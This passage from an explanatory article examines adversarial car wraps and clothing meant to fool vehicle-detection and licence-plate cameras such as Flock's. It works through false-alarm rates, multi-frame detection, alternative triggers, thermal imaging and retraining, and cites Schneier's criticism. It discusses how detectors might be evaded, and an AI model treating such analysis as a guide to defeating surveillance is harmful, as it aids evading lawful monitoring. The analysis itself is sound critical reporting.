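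False alarms limit what an operator can do with such a flag. Suppose one vehicle in 100,000 has an adversarial wrap, and the software flags 95% of those and 0.1% of all others, perhaps because some delivery vans have busy designs. In 20 billion reads, it would correctly flag 190,000 and wrongly flag about 20 million, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. These errors hardly matter if the system only keeps a picture of each flagged car, but if it sends a police officer after the car, nearly every stop would be a mistake.

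### Using several frames

Flock captures six to 12 images per vehicle, which gives the software several chances to detect it. If misses were independent, a pattern that defeats the detector in 90% of images would have a 53% chance of defeating it in all six and a 28% chance in all 12. The real figures would probably be higher, since neighbouring images look alike.

The Peugeot's wrap would have done far worse. YOLOv5 missed the car in 17% of daytime photographs, so if the misses were independent, the chance of six misses in a row would be about one in 40,000.

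Detection depends as much on how the system combines the images as on how many it has. Suppose a wrapped car scores 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.69, 0.66 and 0.71 in six frames. A rule that requires any one frame to score above 0.75 detects the car, while a rule that requires the average to be above 0.75 misses it, because the average is 0.69. The first rule detects more wrapped cars but also accepts more shadows that score high in a single frame. Tracking software can reduce that problem by following an object from frame to frame and accepting lower scores if it moves steadily along the road.

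None of this helps if the camera has to recognise a vehicle before it takes the six to 12 images. The outcome then depends on how many video frames the trigger examines, and Flock's pages don't include that number.

### Heat, motion and other triggers

Triggers that don't depend on appearance, such as induction loops and laser sensors, avoid the problem. Motion detection compares successive frames, and a loud pattern moving along a grey road could make the change between them easier to detect.

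These triggers need extra equipment or produce more useless pictures. A loop requires work on the road, and a motion detector may react to a swaying branch or a passing shadow. Even with a picture, the software still has to recognise the car before a search for "red hatchback" can find it, although investigators could still search by plate if it is readable.

Thermal cameras add a second image in which printed colours matter little. Zhu and colleagues still hid two real cars from a thermal detector about 90% of the time with aluminium stickers, but the stickers were plainly visible to ordinary cameras. A driver would need one covering that works in both colour and heat to defeat a system that combines the two images, and nobody appears to have tested one on a full-size car.

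### Retraining after a pattern appears

Operators can collect a published pattern, put it on simulated cars and train on the results. Fast Company reports that Swearingen keeps his most effective patterns off the project's website to prevent this.

A pattern is hard to keep secret once it is on a car driven in public. Whenever a camera does photograph a wrapped car, the operator gets a sample of the pattern on a real vehicle, in real light and from the camera's own angle. Those samples are more useful for training than an image from a website. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from testing the patterns, so buyers have to rely on the designer's account.

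Operators have the advantage because one software update can reach thousands of cameras, while every driver with a defeated pattern needs a new wrap. Swearingen's model may be able to generate a pattern every minute, but printing and fitting one to a whole car can take a week. Retraining also takes time, and a pattern that only one driver uses might keep working for a while. How long is unknown, because no operator has published a before-and-after test.

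This is also a problem for the clothing that noRecognition sells. Each garment has a pattern generated for one person, so even a careful test of the Yaris wouldn't show whether a particular buyer's shirt works. The noRecognition crowdfunding campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company wrote about it.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), published the day before the Def Con presentation, the security writer Bruce Schneier called such clothing "mostly security theater" and said there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. He added that even a tested design could stop working with the next version of the software. Both points also apply to car wraps. A driver isn't told when a camera's software changes, and would probably learn that a wrap had stopped working only if someone used the records.
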